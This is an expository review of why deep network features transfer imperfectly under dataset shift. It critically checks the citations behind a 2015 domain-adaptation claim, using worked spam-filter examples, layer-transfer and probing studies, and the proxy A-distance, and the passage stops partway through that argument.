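# Why deep network features transfer less well under dataset shift, and why domain discrepancy can be reduced but not removed

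## The claim and the terms it uses

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. The theory that guarantees it good accuracy on new inputs assumes that those inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, and in practice they often do not. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' mail and then wants to use for a new user. The new user broadly agrees with the others about what counts as spam but receives a different mix of mail, so the filter may make more mistakes. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use dataset shift, and they call trying to build models that cope with it domain adaptation.

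Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* that deep neural networks reduce the difference between their training data and a new kind of data but don't remove it, so their error on the new data has no guaranteed limit. Deep networks had been expected to help with dataset shift because they learn abstract features that might hold for many kinds of data.

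Each example consists of an input $x$ (an e-mail) and a label $y$ (spam or wanted). The source domain is the distribution $P_S(X,Y)$ that the labelled training data come from. The target domain is the distribution $P_T(X,Y)$ on which the model must work, and few or none of its examples are labelled. Long and colleagues mostly study the case with no target labels, called unsupervised domain adaptation.

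Risk is the expected error of a model over a whole domain, as opposed to its average error on whatever sample someone happened to collect. If the score only counts right and wrong answers, the target risk of a classifier $h$ is

$$R_T(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_T}[h(x) \neq y],$$

a number between 0 and 1, and the source risk $R_S(h)$ is the same thing for the source. The target risk is the number that matters to the new user. Without target labels nobody can measure it directly, which is why so much of the field consists of attempts to infer it from something else.

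A deep network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer computes from an input are its features, and together they form the representation of the input at that layer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes every layer but the last as building the representation, and the last as a linear predictor on top of it. Errors on the target can arise because the features lack information that the target requires, or because the last layer gives good features the wrong weights.

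Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, train a base network, copy its first $n$ layers into a new network, fill the remaining layers with random weights and train on the new data. If the copied layers stay fixed, their features are called frozen. If training adjusts them too, the process is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large network on a small dataset risks overfitting, where the network fits chance patterns in the sample, so practitioners often freeze the copied layers when data are scarce. In a linear probe, they freeze all the copied layers and train only a new last layer. These methods all use labels for the new data. Unsupervised adaptation has no such labels, so Long and colleagues fine-tune on the labelled source examples instead.

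### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The examples below use a spam filter whose only input is whether the e-mail contains a link.

Under covariate shift the inputs change and the rule from input to label does not: $P_S(X) \neq P_T(X)$ while $P_S(Y|X) = P_T(Y|X)$.

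- Source: 20% of mail has a link; 70% of mail with a link is spam, and 10% of mail without.
- Target: 60% of mail has a link; the spam rates are still 70% and 10%.

A filter that marks all mail with a link as spam has a source risk of $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.14$ and a target risk of $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.22$. No filter with this one input can do better for either user. The risk rises because the new user gets more mail with links, which is harder to classify, so a rise in risk does not by itself prove that anything is wrong with the classifier. The overall share of spam also rises, from 22% to 46%. The definition of covariate shift allows this change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift usually carries no assumption about whether the class proportions stay the same.

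Under label shift, class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: $P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y)$ while $P_S(X|Y) = P_T(X|Y)$. This assumption suits cases where the label causes the input. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of diseases and their symptoms.

- Source: 10% of mail is spam; 60% of spam has a link, and 10% of wanted mail.
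- Target: 50% of mail is spam; the link rates are still 60% and 10%.

In the source, only 40% of the mail with a link is spam, so the best filter delivers everything and has a risk of 0.10. For the new user, that filter is wrong half the time, and marking mail with a link as spam would reduce the risk to 0.25. Covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input completely determines the label.

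Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and label itself, $P_S(Y|X) \neq P_T(Y|X)$.

- Source: 50% of mail has a link; 90% of mail with a link is spam, and 10% of mail without.
- Target: 50% of mail has a link; 30% of mail with a link is spam, and 10% of mail without.

Marking mail that contains a link now has a risk of 0.10 in the source and 0.40 in the target. The inputs follow the same distribution in both, so comparing unlabelled mail from the two could not have revealed this difference, however large the sample.

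This usage follows Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*. They add that adaptation without target labels is generally ill-posed under conditional shift, so researchers usually have to assume something about how the relation may change, for example that it changes only as the inputs move and rescale. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, instead reserve the term for a change in $P(X|Y)$ with the class proportions fixed. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a mixed case, where the link between the label and some of the features changes, but the distribution of the other features given the label and those first features stays the same. For example, age might predict an illness differently in a new city while the symptoms of the illness at each age stay the same.

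In a deep network, whether a shift is benign depends on the representation as well as on the data, because the last layer works on features and never on the raw input. Suppose that mail with a link is either phishing, which is always spam, or a newsletter, which never is. Phishing makes up 90% of the mail with links in the source and 30% in the target. The kind of mail determines the label in the same way for both users, so on the full inputs this is covariate shift. But if a network's features record only the presence of a link, they do not distinguish phishing from newsletters. On those features, the probability that mail with a link is spam is 90% in the source and 30% in the target, as in the conditional-shift example.

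Real datasets rarely differ by only one kind of shift. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) uses Amazon product reviews labeled positive or negative. Reviewers of kitchen appliances write "sturdy" and "malfunctioning", while reviewers of DVDs write "hilarious" and "horrific". The proportion of negative reviews also differs, from about 8% of the training reviews for music to 38% for software.

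### New classes or new inputs

The reviews are an example of a change of domain because the inputs differ but the classes, positive and negative, stay the same. In a change of task, the classes are new. For example, Yosinski and colleagues took ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, divided the classes at random into two groups of 500, and moved layers from a network for one group to a network for the other.

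A failure after a change of task supports different conclusions from a failure after a change of domain. After a change of task, the old last layer is useless because each of its outputs stands for a class that no longer occurs. Someone has to supply labels and train a new one, and poor results may mean that the features never captured the distinctions the new classes need. After a change of domain, the old last layer still has the right outputs and can be applied as it stands. The required distinctions are the same, so if it fails, either they appear differently in the new inputs or the last layer relies on something that held only in the source domain.

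The formal definitions blur this distinction a little. In *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, Pan and Yang define a domain as a space of inputs with a distribution over it, and a task as a set of labels together with $P(Y|X)$. By that definition, the conditional-shift example above is a change of task, even though both users sort their mail into the same two classes. Ben-David and colleagues include the labelling rule in the domain, so under their definition the example is a change of domain. For the 2015 claim, it is more useful to ask only whether the classes are the same.

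### The claim and its four parts

The claim appears in the related-work section of the 2015 paper. Long and colleagues first observe that earlier deep methods depend on representations that transfer "across different tasks". Then they write that "the domain discrepancy can be alleviated, but not removed, by deep neural networks". Domain discrepancy measures how much the source and target inputs or features differ, without using labels. In their next sentence, they say that dataset shift limits the transferability of deep networks and results in "statistically unbounded risk for target tasks". The three sentences therefore move from tasks to domains and back to tasks.

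Together with what the paper's introduction says about depth, the claim has four parts, and each rests on earlier work.

1. Features turn from general to specific with depth. The first layer of an image network responds to edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any photographs, and the last layer responds to the particular classes in training. The citation is to Yosinski and colleagues.
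2. Depth narrows the gap between domains. For this Long and colleagues cite Glorot and colleagues.
3. Some gap remains. The citation is again to Glorot and colleagues.
4. The remaining gap leaves target risk without a bound. Here they cite Ben-David and colleagues, and Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, who extended the earlier theory to other ways of scoring errors.

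The support for the claim looks uneven even before checking the cited works. The evidence for the general-to-specific part comes from a change of task. Long and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that Yosinski's method needs many labelled target examples and does not apply directly to domain adaptation, but they still call that study their primary motivation.

The claim that depth narrows the gap rests on the 2011 paper by Glorot and colleagues. Long and colleagues cite the same paper in their introduction when they write that the higher layers of a network "may enlarge the domain discrepancy", because deep representations make the domains easier to tell apart. Depth cannot both shrink and enlarge the same measured gap, so either "discrepancy" means two things here or one of the two sentences is wrong about what the 2011 paper found.

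The citations for this claim also changed from paper to paper. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks* (2016), Long and three others from the same group wrote that deep features "can only reduce, but not remove" the discrepancy. They cited Glorot and an adaptation paper by Tzeng and colleagues in one place, and Yosinski in another. The related-work section of the joint-adaptation paper cites only Yosinski. That study of new classes compares classification accuracy, so it is an odd source for a claim about the distance between two domains.

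When each prediction is scored as right or wrong, risk cannot exceed 1, so "unbounded" can only mean that theory guarantees no useful limit below that. Both works cited for this claim prove upper limits on target error, but these give a guarantee only under certain conditions. The word "remaining" is also questionable, because in the conditional-shift example there is no gap between the two users' inputs and the risk still quadruples. Long and colleagues try to remove the discrepancy by training the upper layers to give source and target similar features. If the example's result can occur inside a real network, removing the discrepancy would not be enough to limit the risk.

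Yosinski's layer experiment tests whether features change from general to specific across a network's layers, and a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds tests whether poor transfer comes from the features or from the last layer. Four cases test whether network depth or breadth of data narrows the gap between domains, and how much of it remains: product reviews, office photographs, tissue slides from a new hospital, and CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on a very broad collection of captioned images. This report uses the theory of Ben-David and colleagues and a constructed case of perfect alignment to check whether the remaining gap is what leaves the risk without a bound.

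## Moving layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski and colleagues asked how far up a network the features stay useful for classes it has never seen. They define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which those features work for another task B. By this definition, how general a layer is depends on the choice of B.

ImageNet was split at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. The base network for each half was an eight-layer convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. For every $n$ from 1 to 7, the first $n$ layers of each base network were copied into a new network for the other half. At $n = 7$ only the last layer is new, so this case is a linear probe if the copied layers are frozen. Training one network took nine and a half days on a graphics processor, so there are only a few runs for each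 $n$.

### A network's own layers as a control

If the new network does worse on B than a network trained on B from the start, the features from A may not suit B, but cutting a network in two can also do damage by itself. Neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, so a filter in layer 4 may be useful only in combination with certain weights in layer 5. If someone freezes the lower part and replaces the upper part with random weights, training may fail to find a matching upper part again because the lower part can no longer adjust. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation.

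To measure the loss from splitting the network, they copied the B network's first $n$ layers into a new network, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on B. The copied features were learned on B, so any loss here comes from separating them from the upper layers they were trained with. Any further loss when the layers come from A is due to their specialisation to A.

A network trained from scratch on one half of ImageNet classifies 62.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall when its own first one or two layers are copied back and the rest are retrained, and it barely falls when the copied layers come from the other half. With three to five copied layers, the control network, which gets its own layers back, loses accuracy, most of all at layers 4 and 5, so lost co-adaptation causes most of the drop there. With six or seven, the control is almost back at 62.5% because only one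 or two layers have to be relearned. The network with layers from the other half still falls short at that depth because its copied features are specialised. Without the control, the whole drop at layers 4 and 5 could easily have been attributed to specialised features.

When the two halves are random, accuracy drops by about 8% at the top copied layer. Random halves resemble each other, since ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat and each half gets six or seven of them. For a harder test, the researchers put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other, sorting 68 doubtful classes by hand (pizza went with the man-made things, strawberries with the natural ones). Accuracy then dropped by 25% at the top copied layer. Layers copied from the dissimilar half still did better than layers of random weights, which brought accuracy down to near chance from the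 third layer on.

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss. Networks that started from the other half's layers and then trained fully on B beat the 62.5% network by 1.6% on average over all seven values of $n$, and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the transferred networks also beat networks that started from layers already trained on B and trained for just as long, by 1.4%. So upper layers that are "specific", in the sense that they transfer poorly when frozen, are still a better starting point than random weights, even with 645,000 labelled images to train on.

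The experiment changes the task but not the domain, so it leaves out most of what the 2015 claim is about. Both halves come from one dataset and share no classes, so the results cannot show what happens when the same object looks different. The man-made and natural halves do differ in their inputs, but their classes differ too, and nobody can tell which difference caused the 25% drop. Long and colleagues used these results to decide which layers to freeze and which to align, even though they had no target labels with which to retrain the upper layers.

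### Early layers on unfamiliar images

The lower layers look less universal on images that are unlike ImageNet's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, trained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on twelve other datasets. These included bird photographs, satellite images, clip art and ultrasound scans. For each layer they computed

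$$T = \frac{\text{mean}\,|w_{\text{random}} - w_{\text{tuned}}|}{\text{mean}\,|w_{\text{ImageNet}} - w_{\text{tuned}}|},$$

where $w_{\text{random}}$ stands for the layer's random starting weights, $w_{\text{ImageNet}}$ for its weights after ImageNet and $w_{\text{tuned}}$ for its weights after fine-tuning. A value above 1 means that training on ImageNet brought the layer closer to where it ended up.

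The first layer scored low on all twelve datasets. Nearly every curve rose over the first two layers and then fell. Without those two layers, nine datasets showed the familiar decline from bottom to top, while the ultrasound scans and the two sets of 32-pixel photographs showed no trend. Chen and colleagues think that edges and textures in such images differ too much from those in ImageNet. They also found that the first layers receive larger corrections than the middle ones at the start of fine-tuning on birds or flowers.

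This is evidence that the first layer fits new images imperfectly, but it doesn't show that freezing it would reduce accuracy. Weights can change a lot with little effect on accuracy, and Yosinski and colleagues froze two layers with almost no loss. The measure also depends heavily on the amount of data. In a regression over the twelve datasets, having more training images lowered the score far more than distance from ImageNet did. Every dataset got 100 passes of training, so a larger one gave the weights more steps to drift.

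A change of domain can even reverse the usual order. Zama Ramirez, Tonioni and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Across Tasks and Domains*, worked with computer-generated street scenes and photographs of real streets. They wanted to label every pixel of the real photographs as road, person, building and so on, and had such labels only for the generated scenes. For both sets they had depth, the distance from the camera to each point. They proceeded in four steps:

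1. Train one network to predict depth on both sets.
2. Train another to label pixels in the generated scenes.
3. On the generated scenes, train a small network that converts features of the depth network into features of the labelling network.
4. Apply that converter to the real photographs.

They repeated the procedure with features from four depths of a ResNet-50. On generated scenes, the share of correctly labelled pixels was about the same at every depth, but a stricter score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell as the features got deeper. On real photographs, both scores rose with depth. With the deepest features, the method labelled 64% of real pixels correctly, against 28% for a network trained only on labelled generated scenes.

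Zama Ramirez and colleagues explain this by saying that shallow features are tied to a domain's appearance and deep ones to concepts that both domains share. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, because new classes need distinctions that the upper layers may have dropped, whereas a new appearance with the same classes mostly disturbs the layers that process appearance. But their deep features benefited from a depth network that had also trained on real streets. When they trained a separate depth network for each domain, the share of correct real pixels fell to 29%.

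Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested networks trained only on source data. ("OOD", out of distribution, means data unlike the training data.) They kept the classes the same but changed the inputs or their relation to the labels, then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer with labelled target examples. In ResNets, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points on digits whose colour goes with different labels in the target, by 6.3 on corrupted photographs in 10 classes and 1.6 in 100 classes, and by 6.3 on the group with the lowest accuracy in a set of faces. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, the differences were only +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points. The gains are somewhat overstated, since the researchers used target data to choose the layer.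 Still, they show that keeping the classes fixed is not enough to make deep features transfer better. It probably matters more whether training has covered both domains.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *The Tunnel Effect* that the upper layers of a large network can be unnecessary and even harmful. They trained several kinds of network on small images, mainly from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and fitted a linear probe to every layer. The probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 in VGG-19, a plain 19-layer convolutional network, and at layer 20 in a 34-layer ResNet. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

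The tunnel adds little accuracy, but it changes the features. Images of the same class cluster together, the classes move apart, and the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably drops to about the number of classes. The tunnel discards details that don't help distinguish the ten classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes for ten new classes from another dataset, accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it.

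So far this agrees with the picture of specialised upper layers and supplies a mechanism for it, but their next experiment fits less well. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each round. With the second tunnel on the first extractor, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% for the original pair. With the first tunnel on the second extractor, it was 50.7%. In this network, the extractor (the lower layers) was specific to its task, while the tunnel (the upper layers) could be swapped without losing accuracy.

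Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the swap with an 18-layer ResNet and 100 ImageNet classes, split into two tasks of 50. Exchanging the tunnels lowered accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with 32-pixel images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with 224-pixel images, so the upper layers had learned something about their own classes. A likely reason for the disagreement is that sorting tiny photographs into five classes is too easy a task for a 19-layer network. Masarczyk and colleagues report that a tunnel trained on few classes does badly on a task with more.

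### Training choices that move the turning point

Harun and colleagues also object to where the 2023 study puts the start of the tunnel, because it goes by accuracy on the original classes. In one of their networks, the probe for the original classes reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, while accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. They go by the other datasets instead. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of a probe on the best layer and $a_p$ its accuracy on the last layer before the classifier, the network retains

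$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

percent of its best performance on the new data. A network with $r = 100$ has no tunnel. They trained 64 networks with different architectures, image sizes and training data, and fitted 8,604 probes.

| Choice in training | Comparison | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips of the training images | without → with | 64% → 78% |
| Depth | 11 → 17 layers | 89% → 69% |
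| Shrinking the image in the first two stages (32-pixel images) | yes → no | 65% → 84% |
| Size of the first filters | 3×3 → 7×7 | 77% → 67% |
| Weights per training image | 75 → 168 | 87% → 63% |

The last two rows compare a VGG network with a ResNet. These networks differ in ways other than the property listed, so the rows for image crops, depth and early shrinking are stronger evidence.

The number of classes had the largest effect on $r$ in their statistical analysis. To separate this effect from that of the number of images, they held the training set at 10,000 images and divided these among 10, 50 or 100 classes. Using more classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images with the number of classes fixed at 100 had comparatively little effect. Masarczyk and colleagues had likewise found that a much larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 produced a tunnel just as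 long. They had also found that adding layers to a simple fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, which began at layer 4 regardless of the network's depth.

Larger images helped too, though the effect on $r$ was small. Going from 32 to 224 pixels moved the start of the tunnel from layer 9 to layer 13 in a 17-layer network. Image size had a large effect on a measure that also depends on how high the accuracy is. The two measures differ because $r$ compares a network only with itself, so a network with poor features at every layer can still retain 100% of its low accuracy.

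Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80%, and 4 had practically none. These counts are weak evidence of how common tunnels are in practice, since half of the networks were trained without any crops or flips and many were trained only on tiny images. Among eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. Harun and colleagues therefore revise the hypothesis, proposing that the length of the extractor is proportional to the diversity of the training inputs and that the tunnel vanishes with enough diversity. Their data support the direction of that relation but don't establish that it is proportional.

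The ImageNet halves of 2014 had 500 classes each and larger images, so this work would predict a mild loss at the top. The 8% loss for random halves fits that prediction. The loss was 25% between the man-made and natural halves, which had about as many classes, so the number of training classes cannot fully explain the loss. It also matters whether those classes require the same distinctions as the new ones.

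### Layer by layer in current models

Large language models are trained to predict text instead of classes, and their last layer serves that task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested features from every layer of several such models on 32 other tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, grouping similar texts and ranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last by 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The researchers suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training task, much as the top layers did for the 500 classes.

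Skean and colleagues tested five vision models, and in four of them performance improved steadily up to the last layer. The exception, AIM, peaked in its middle layers. It learns by predicting each patch of an image from the patches before it, just as most language models predict each word from the words before it. They concluded that this autoregressive training causes the peak.

That conclusion has not held up well for images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a vision model from Meta that learns by matching images with text, without any autoregressive prediction. Its best general features also lie in intermediate layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw in the test. Skean and colleagues had measured the vision models on ImageNet, which was part of those models' training data. On eleven other benchmarks, the last layers of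 a vision transformer with 86 million weights did worse the further the new data seemed to be from ImageNet. The researchers had no direct measure of this distance. They ranked the datasets by how well the model did after fine-tuning, and a dataset can be hard for other reasons.

A larger study led by the same researcher removes most of that doubt. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features of clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast at three levels of severity. The classes and objects stay the same, so only the domain changes, and by a known amount. As the severity rose, the best layer moved earlier in the network, and reading the features from the best place gave a larger gain over the output of the last layer.

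The study covers 15 vision models from four families, with up to 7 billion weights, and 18 datasets. The gain from choosing the best place was larger on datasets that the models found harder, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and smaller for families trained on more data. It cut the error by 15.7% in the family with the least training data and by 7.6% in the one with the most. The autoregressive family, with an intermediate amount of training data, came in between at 10.8%. The families also differ in architecture and data quality, so the comparison doesn't establish that more data causes the smaller gain. Even so, the result is consistent with the experiments on the number of classes, in which broader training pushed the turning point up.

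In these vision models, the best features most often still came from inside the last layer. A transformer layer consists of several steps, and the activation in its feedforward part usually gave better features than the layer's output. Some of what looks like specialisation in the top layer may therefore come from reading the layer at the wrong point.

The same caution applies to language models. In nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, the best place to read features was always between 50% and 70% of the way up, and using it improved accuracy on 24 classification tasks by 2.0 to 4.1 points. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the test results to find the best place. Reading the ordinary layer output at 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. The middle of a language model is a better source of features than the end, but for classification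 the advantage is modest unless one also picks the right step within the layer.

*Vertical Fusion* (2026) offers another measure of what the last layer loses. In a vision transformer from the DINOv2 family, at least one of the eleven earlier layers was right for 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer got wrong, depending on the dataset. These figures are also upper limits on what could be recovered, because with eleven tries some will be right by luck, and a practical method would have to know which layer to use.

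In both 2026 studies by Odonnat's group, when the new data were unlike the training data, accuracy peaked in the middle of the network before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the new data, it rose all the way to the last layer. The upper layers had specialised again, this time in the new data. But the fine-tuning used labels from the new data, which unsupervised adaptation does not have.

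## Review classifiers moved between product types

Glorot and colleagues wanted a program that learns from labelled reviews of one kind of product to recognise positive and negative reviews of another kind. They had unlabelled reviews of the second kind but no labelled ones. Long and colleagues cite this work for the claim that some domain discrepancy remains.

A small benchmark of the Amazon reviews covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews of each and several thousand more without labels. Each of the four can serve as the source for the other three, which makes twelve transfer tasks. The full collection holds more than 340,000 reviews of 22 kinds of product. Each review is represented as a list of 5,000 zeros and ones, one for each of the most frequent words and two-word phrases, showing whether it occurs in the review.

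### Features from unlabelled reviews

The features come from an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Glorot and colleagues used a denoising auto-encoder, which receives a damaged copy of the input and has to restore the original. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Erase each term that occurs in a review with a fixed probability. A probability of 80% usually worked best.
2. Train a network with a hidden layer of 5,000 units to restore the full review from what is left. This step uses reviews of all product types and no labels.
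3. Keep the hidden layer's values as the new features. For a deeper system, train another auto-encoder on them.
4. Train a linear classifier on the labelled reviews of one product type, described by the new features, and test it on another type.

To restore missing words, the network has to learn which words go together. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the benefit with the phrase "energy efficient". The phrase does not appear in book reviews, so a classifier trained on their words gives it no weight. An auto-encoder also trained on kitchen reviews has learned that the phrase tends to occur near words like "good" and "love", so its features for the phrase resemble its features for those words. The classifier can learn how to weight those features from the book reviews.

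The table gives the average error on the new product type.

| Method | 4 product types | 22 product types |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the words | 24.3% | 14.5% |
| Best earlier method with a stated average | 21.3% | – |
| Network with one hidden layer, trained only on labelled reviews | – | 13.9% |
| Auto-encoder features, one layer | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Auto-encoder features, three layers | – | 10.9% |

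The figure for the earlier method comes from its own paper, which used a larger vocabulary and a different split of the reviews. The two columns are not comparable because the small benchmark has a higher share of negative reviews. A program that always answers "positive" would be wrong 50% of the time on the small benchmark, but only about 19% of the time on average in the full collection. This makes the fall from 14.5% to 10.9% more impressive than it looks.

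For each target product type in the small benchmark, a classifier trained with the new features on reviews of one other type beat a classifier trained on the words of the target type's own labelled reviews.

Depth contributed modestly to this. On 22 product types, the first auto-encoder layer reduced error by 3.0 points, and the next two together reduced it by 0.6. A hidden layer trained only on labelled reviews also reduced error by just 0.6 points. The breadth of the unlabelled data mattered more. Features from an auto-encoder trained on all four benchmark types transferred better than features from one trained only on the source and the target. This agrees with the street-scene results, where deep features transferred well only if the network had trained on both domains.

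### The proxy A-distance

Glorot and colleagues also measured how different the product types look, before and after the auto-encoder. They used the proxy A-distance, which rests on a simple idea: if two sets of data are alike, no classifier can learn to tell them apart. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, spell out how to compute it:

1. Pool source and target examples and label each one with its domain. The sentiment labels play no part.
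2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Train linear classifiers on one half to predict the domain, with many settings of the parameter that controls how closely they fit the data.
4. Measure their errors on the other half and call the lowest one $\varepsilon$.

The distance is then

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

| Error $\varepsilon$ in telling the domains apart | Proxy A-distance |
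|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than guessing) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 |

The procedure pushes the value up by picking the best classifier on the same data used to score it. Ajakan and colleagues also warn that the value tends to grow with the number of features, but this has little effect on the 2011 comparison because the auto-encoder replaced 5,000 words with 5,000 features.

Sentiment classifiers transferred better between product types with the auto-encoder's features, even though those features increased the distance between the types. A linear classifier could tell a book review from a kitchen review more easily after the auto-encoder than before. Glorot and colleagues had expected good features to reduce the distance, because Ben-David and colleagues had proved an upper limit on target error that rises with the distance between domains.

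They suggested that the auto-encoder had separated information about the product from information about sentiment. In the raw text, one word often carries both. "Sturdy", for example, is praise, but it also suggests that the review is about a kitchen appliance rather than a film. If some features respond mainly to the product and others mainly to the opinion, both become easier to predict, and a sentiment classifier can ignore the product features.

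To test this, they trained classifiers with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, so that each classifier keeps only the features it needs most. Six told pairs of product types apart, and five recognised sentiment, one for each type and one for all four together. They then counted how many classifiers of each kind had kept each feature. With perfect separation, the two kinds would share no features. The raw words were far from this pattern, and the auto-encoder's features came much closer.

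The test supports the explanation but does not prove it. It compares two histograms, and the overlap shrank but did not disappear. A penalty of this kind also tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the others, so a feature that the sentiment classifiers dropped may still contain information about sentiment.

### What the 2015 citation gets wrong

Long and colleagues describe this result correctly in their introduction, where they write that higher layers may enlarge the discrepancy. They later write that deep networks alleviate it, which does not match the source they cite. Glorot and colleagues found that the error on new product types fell, but the only discrepancy they measured rose. Their 2011 measurement is also poor evidence about whether depth raises or lowers the discrepancy, because the features came from a single hidden layer. Long and colleagues' own measurement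 on photographs, discussed in a later section, also gave a larger distance for deep features than for raw images.

Chen, Xu and colleagues replaced the auto-encoder with a linear one whose weights they could compute directly instead of training them gradually. On the full collection of reviews, this cut the training time for one layer from more than two days to about five minutes. With five layers, the average error over 380 transfer tasks was 10.3%, compared with 13.9% for the raw words. The proxy A-distance rose again, which surprised them too.

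Part of that rise probably came from how the new representation was constructed. It joins the outputs of all the layers to the original list of words, so a linear classifier can ignore the added outputs, and the best one cannot do worse than on the words alone. With five layers and 5,000 words, it also contains 30,000 numbers instead of 5,000. The 2011 result has neither weakness, so it is the better evidence.

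Ajakan and colleagues reproduced the 2012 rise and wrote that it "seems to contradict the theory". Averaged over the twelve tasks, a linear classifier had an error of 24.4% on the words and 19.8% on the auto-encoder features. A small network trained on those features had an error of 19.1%. Retraining it with a penalty for features that reveal the product type lowered the distance and reduced the error to 18.3%. The penalty therefore reduced the error by roughly 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for the auto-encoder features, which had made the product type easier to detect.

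### Why the distance can grow

It seems odd that a network could make two domains more different when it has nothing to work with except the inputs. The full statistical difference between them cannot in fact grow. Its standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$TV(P_S, P_T) = \max_A |P_S(A) - P_T(A)|.$$

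It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. Suppose a layer $g$ turns inputs into features. The event that the features land in some set $B$ is the same as the event that the input was one of those that $g$ sends to $B$. Every difference that exists among the features therefore existed among the inputs, and

$$TV(g(P_S), g(P_T)) \le TV(P_S, P_T).$$

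This is a form of the data-processing inequality. It holds for every layer, trained or not, if the source and target pass through the same network.

The proxy A-distance estimates something narrower. Take a classifier that answers "source" for inputs in a set $A$ and "target" for all others, and let half of the examples come from each domain. Its error is $\varepsilon = \tfrac12(1 - P_S(A)) + \tfrac12 P_T(A)$, so

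$$2(1 - 2\varepsilon) = 2\,(P_S(A) - P_T(A)).$$

If the classifier can use any set $A$, the largest possible value is twice the total variation distance. A linear classifier can only use sets on one side of a flat boundary, so it may miss most of the difference. A layer can rearrange the data so that a flat boundary captures differences that it missed before.

A four-point example shows this. Suppose the source produces $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ with equal probability, and the target produces $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, also with equal probability. The domains share no points, so the total variation distance is 1. No straight line separates the source points from the target points. The best line isolates one point and classifies three of the four correctly, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and a distance of $2(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$.

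A layer that multiplies the two coordinates maps both source points to $1$ and both target points to $-1$. A linear classifier can now separate the domains without error, so the distance computed from its error is 2. The total variation distance is still 1, because the domains already had no points in common. An ordinary network layer can also make the domains linearly separable. It computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$ and replaces negative numbers with zero. The two results add up to 2 for the source points and 0 for the target points.

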